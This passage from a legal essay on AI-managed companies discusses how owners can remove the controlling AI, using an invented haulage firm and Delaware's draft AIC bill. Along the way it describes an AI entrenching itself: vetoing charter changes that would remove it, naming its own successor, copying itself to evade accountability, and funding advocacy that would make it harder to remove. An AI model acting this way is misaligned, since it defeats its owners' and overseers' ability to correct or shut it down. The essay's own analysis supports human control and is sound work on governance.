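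Courts can fine a human controller, ban them from office or send them to prison. No legal system has made an AI a legal person, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), and nobody can jail one, so courts look for a human to hold responsible. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) adds that a corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to humans, while even an AI's makers may not understand its actions. SpaceX's shareholders cannot remove Musk, but the threat of a lawsuit still gives him a reason to behave. When an AI is in charge, that threat falls on people who may not control the AI, so being able to remove it matters more.

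Copying can also make AI-run companies harder to correct. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that two researchers have warned such companies could clone themselves to avoid accountability. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create and that many run on the same model, so one defect can cause harm through all of them at once (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Unlike a board that replaces a bad chief executive with a different person, a company that replaces a faulty AI with another built on the same model may get the same fault.

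### What counts as removing an AI

Suppose the owners of Larkspur Freight, the invented haulage company, vote to remove the AI system that runs it. They first have to revoke its authority by cancelling every document that lets it act for Larkspur and telling the bank and the customers. A customer who hasn't been told can often hold Larkspur to a contract the system makes afterwards. The owners also have to end the system's access to accounts, passwords and servers, and find any copies of it. Then they need another way to plan the routes so that the lorries can keep running.

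Doing only part of this can leave the AI in control. If the owners change the passwords but keep a rule that Larkspur must follow the system, they are breaking their own rules. If they only swap the model, the new one gets the same protected position.

The rules must also define which AI the owners are removing. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", a single legal person made up of many constantly changing AI entities. The proposal is mainly about liability, but it suggests a way to define the AI being removed by its job instead of its model. At Larkspur, "the system" could mean whatever software makes the company's decisions, together with its copies, updated versions and any successor it chose. If the definition left out successors, a dismissed system could be replaced by one it had chosen, much as Toll Brothers' Continuing Directors could approve their own replacements.

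Owners cannot vote on every software patch, so a workable rule would allow routine fixes without approval and require human approval for a new underlying model, new goals or wider powers. Some harmful changes would still escape review, because a small update can alter a system's behaviour in ways its supplier did not expect.

A company can remove an AI from office without deleting it. Larkspur, for example, could store the model or return it to the supplier. People who think AI systems may have interests of their own can therefore support a strong removal right without first deciding what the company owes the system afterwards.

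### Two drafts that fail

Vera, Larkspur's founder, wants the AI to run the company after she retires. Suppose she keeps Larkspur as a Delaware corporation and adds a charter clause requiring the directors to carry out every recommendation the AI makes. Changing the clause takes two thirds of the 1,000 votes. Vera has 400 and the other owners have 600.

In 2030 the system misreads a change in fuel prices and starts accepting loads that lose Larkspur $20,000 a month. The mistake is unintentional, and Larkspur has $1 million in the bank.

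The other owners can replace all three directors, but the clause binds the new ones too. Only the board can propose a charter amendment, and the clause also covers that decision, so the system can protect itself by recommending against the change. Even if the board did propose the amendment, the other owners would be 67 votes short of passing it.

The directors could refuse the loads. If someone sued them for breaking the charter, they would argue that a charter cannot give the board's powers to software. They would probably win, although no court has ruled on such a clause. But directors who think the system is usually right and do not want to be sued might let the losses continue for months. An owner who waited more than three years to sue could also be too late under *Moelis*. Larkspur would argue that the clause is at worst voidable, because its charter could lawfully have given the same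 powers to a company run by the AI.

Vera could instead turn Larkspur into an LLC and make Pilot, the company that acts on the system's decisions, its permanent manager. Nobody could then refuse the loads. The covenant of good faith doesn't protect against an honest mistake, and at $20,000 a month the money would last 50 months. If the agreement also lets Pilot name its successor and a court removes Pilot for bad faith, an identical copy might replace it.

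The corporation is the safer of these two drafts, because three humans still stand between the system and the bank account.

### The corrected agreement

Vera can keep the LLC and fix the agreement. The owners still hold 1,000 units, which now carry votes.

Holders of 501 units can dismiss Pilot at any time without giving a reason. The dismissal also covers the system, its copies and any successor it has chosen. Ruth, a retired haulage manager with no connection to Pilot, keeps a second set of passwords. A private agreement cannot fully protect the right to dismiss Pilot, because the people who sign it can agree to change it. Vera can come close by requiring every member and Ruth to consent before the clause can be weakened. A legislature could make the right mandatory, as section 141(k) does for the directors of most corporations. *R&R Capital* shows why that would be worth doing, since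 the Russet brothers' companies had signed away the right to seek dissolution before they fell out with their manager.

Pilot has no say over amendments. The agreement also has to address who can start one. If only the manager can call meetings or circulate proposals, it can block a change without voting on it, just as a corporate board can by declining to propose a charter amendment. At Larkspur, any member with 100 units can call a vote.

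Pilot's appointment ends after two years unless holders of 501 units vote to renew it. Units that nobody votes count against renewal, so the people who want the AI to stay have to organise the vote. Vera's 400 units would not be enough. Larkspur could lose a good manager because its members forgot to vote, so a human deputy takes over until they decide. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but could not keep the company going without him. Larkspur would be in much the same position if its staff forgot how to plan routes, so the deputy also runs the lorries without the AI for one week each year.

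Ruth or any member can sue in the Court of Chancery. Ruth can also suspend Pilot for up to 30 days while the members vote. If she dies or resigns, the court appoints a replacement. A company with no human members would need a public official in her role, and only a statute can provide one.

Finally, the agreement declares void any term or contract that breaks these rules. In *Holifield v. XRI Investment Holdings* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court held that when an LLC agreement makes a forbidden transfer of units void, the transfer stays void even if the other side acquiesced to it. The same reasoning should stop Pilot from defending a forbidden term or contract by pointing to a delay in challenging it. That reasoning probably still holds after *Moelis*, which concerned the corporation statute and not the wording of a company's own agreement, but no court has decided the question.

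| Question | Corporation that must obey the AI | LLC managed by Pilot | Corrected LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the controller? | Nobody directly, though 501 votes can replace the directors | Nobody | Holders of 501 units |
| Who can change the removal rule? | The board and two thirds of the votes, if the AI recommends it | Only people whose changes Pilot accepts | Every member and Ruth together, if the change weakens it |
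| When does the power expire? | Never | Never | Every two years, unless holders of 501 units renew it |
| Who can step in? | The Court of Chancery, if a stockholder sues | The Court of Chancery, mainly for bad faith | Ruth, or the Court of Chancery if she or any member sues |

Under the corrected agreement, Ruth can suspend Pilot the day she learns about the fuel mistake. Someone has to tell her, so a bookkeeper who does not rely on the system should prepare the monthly accounts.

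### Delaware's draft law

Delaware may soon let an AI manage a company openly. In June 2026, a state committee that had been studying business uses of AI proposed a testing ground for such companies, according to Spotlight Delaware. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill, would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Each AIC would have an AI agent as its manager and exactly one member, who could be a person or a Delaware entity. A test could last up to 24 months. Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the bill was still a draft on 19 November.

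The draft is weakest on removal. It defines the manager as the AI agent "that the member has designated", which suggests that the member can designate a different one. But it does not expressly let the member dismiss the agent, and someone might use an operating agreement to try to make the first choice permanent. The member could apparently still retrain the agent, because the agreement cannot override the member's power to change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training". The draft also gives the member a right to dissolve the company, but does not list that right among the terms an agreement cannot change.

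The draft also does not bar an AI veto over amendments. The operating agreement sets the conditions for changing it, and those conditions could include the agent's consent.

The draft handles expiry better. The tests are time-limited, and the whole act would lapse 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. But an AIC can otherwise exist indefinitely, so a permanent version of the law would need a separate rule on renewing the agent's appointment.

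The Delaware General Assembly's draft is strongest in its rules on who can intervene. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that broke the law, ran short of capital or strayed from its stated purpose. The state could also suspend a test immediately, and each applicant must swear that it can terminate its agent. The draft would also make an AI's intent easier to prove, because it presumes that an agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends any consequence a prudent person would foresee.

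Bayern's method of leaving a company with no members would fail, because an AIC without a member dissolves and no agreement can change that. His method of having two companies own each other is harder to stop. The draft forbids one AIC from being the member of another, but an ordinary Delaware LLC can be the member, and that LLC could itself follow an AI. During the testing period, the committee that approves applicants could reject such an LLC. A permanent law should require a chain of ownership that ends with a human.

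*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) treats the off-switch problem as already solved for AI-run corporations, since governments can dissolve the companies they create. Governments do have that legal power, but an official must first discover the problem, and dissolving one company does not affect copies of its AI elsewhere. Under the Delaware draft, a dissolved AIC could keep trading for a reasonable time while it winds up. Owners who can dismiss the manager have a quicker and less destructive remedy.

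Argentina may require less human involvement than Delaware. In May 2026 President Javier Milei sent the Senate a draft law that would create a category for AI-operated businesses that need no human boss (PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026)).

### Holding companies and liability

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a different approach that uses two ordinary companies. An AI runs the operating company from day to day, and a human controls the holding company that owns it. The holding company can veto decisions and shut the AI down. Certain events, including crime, security breaches and prohibited activities such as weapons work, suspend the AI automatically, and the holding company then takes direct control. Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus, where one company can serve as the director of another.

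This structure would satisfy most of the five rules as long as the human in charge of the holding company is willing to act. But the proposal does not explain who replaces that person if they become ill, lose interest or start following the AI's advice on everything. The AI's authority also has no end date, so it continues if the human does nothing.

Brensing wants the structure to support cooperation between humans and AI, not mainly to keep humans in control. He lists "arbitrary shutdown" among the human abuses to prevent, and expects publicity and legal risk to discourage intervention. They would also discourage justified shutdowns, since the person deciding rarely knows at the time how the decision will look later. Half of the operating company's profits would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, partly for the recognition of artificial entities. A successful company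 of this kind would therefore fund a campaign that could make its own AI harder to remove.

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) opposes any legal personhood for AI. Its recommendations include control by natural persons, registration and readable decisions.

Strine, who decided *Rohe* and later became Delaware's chief justice, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that if AI causes harm through an entity without human fiduciaries, liability should pass up the chain of ownership to the first company with human investors, a human governing body and enough money to pay. If there is no such company, the individual investors should pay.

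Strine's rule would give owners a strong reason to keep a working off switch, but it would not create one, and it would not work for a company with no owners, because there would be no one to hold liable. The Delaware draft, by contrast, generally shields the member from an AIC's debts if the company has enough capital, unless the member used the company for fraud or let it act outside its purpose. Zucca's work suggests that capital requirements for each company are weak protection, because an owner can split a business into many small AI entities. Strine's rule would still make that owner liable for all of them.

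### Can someone capture the removal power?

Whoever can remove the AI also has power over the company. They might refuse to remove it because its supplier pays them, or might replace it with a system that serves their own interests.

Delaware's plan illustrates the first worry. John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez announced it together in Fortune (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay founded Norm Ai, the company building the system, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Under the draft, the Secretary would run the programme, chair the committee that oversees it and appoint two of that committee's ten voting members. Nobody could appeal the committee's decisions to a court, and the companies' filings would be exempt from public records requests. In October the chairman of the House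 Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026)). Officials often work with industry on new laws, and none of this proves that anyone acted improperly, but it does show how few people might decide whether an AI can keep running a company.

Larkspur could reduce the risk by letting any one of three people suspend Pilot, instead of only Ruth. If the supplier has an independent 20% chance of winning over each of them, it has a 0.8% chance of winning over all three. But if each person has a 5% chance of wrongly suspending Pilot in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful suspension rises from 5% to about 14%. That is acceptable for a 30-day pause but not for a permanent dismissal, which should still take 501 units. These figures also don't hold if all three people take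 advice from the same AI model, because one fault or one persuasive argument could then affect them all.

Making an AI unremovable doesn't solve the serious problem of capture. Whoever chose the AI's goals and wrote its instructions would already have captured the company, and nobody could undo it. If Ruth is bribed, she can be replaced by someone who may be harder to bribe.

### Limits and decision-makers

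Owners who can change any rule can drop a safety rule when it starts to cost them money, so some limits on an AI should be hard to loosen. Larkspur's agreement might forbid the AI from paying out more than $50,000 without a human signature, or from copying itself onto servers Larkspur does not control. Holders of 501 units could tighten these limits immediately, but loosening them could require 800 units, Ruth's consent and a six-month wait.

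A permanent spending limit is consistent with the case against entrenched controllers. Vera only has to predict that large unsigned payments will remain a bad idea, whereas making Pilot the permanent controller would require her to predict the quality of every decision it will ever make, including decisions about situations nobody has imagined. A mistaken limit would block some of Larkspur's useful transactions, which is much less harmful than a mistaken choice of controller that could ruin the company.

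Lawyers can disguise one kind of clause as the other, but a reader can tell them apart by asking whether the clause would still make sense if Larkspur replaced the AI. The $50,000 limit would, but a clause giving "the route-planning system" the final decision on safety would not, because it protects a particular decision-maker. The members' right to dismiss Pilot passes this test, since it works the same way whoever manages the company. No court has adopted this distinction, but it is consistent with section 141(k), which protects the owners' power to remove directors and leaves them free to choose who the directors are.

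Limits should be changeable, but only slowly, because even good ones go out of date. With inflation at 3% a year, $50,000 would lose half its value in about 24 years, and Larkspur would need human signatures for fairly ordinary purchases.

The limits should also be specific. If the agreement required Larkspur to "act safely" and left the system to interpret those words, entrenching the limit would also entrench the system as its interpreter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe AI systems that would interpret an institution's founding goals as well as pursue them, which is part of why the institution could last so long. At Larkspur, Ruth or a judge should decide what a limit means, even when the system can make the better argument.
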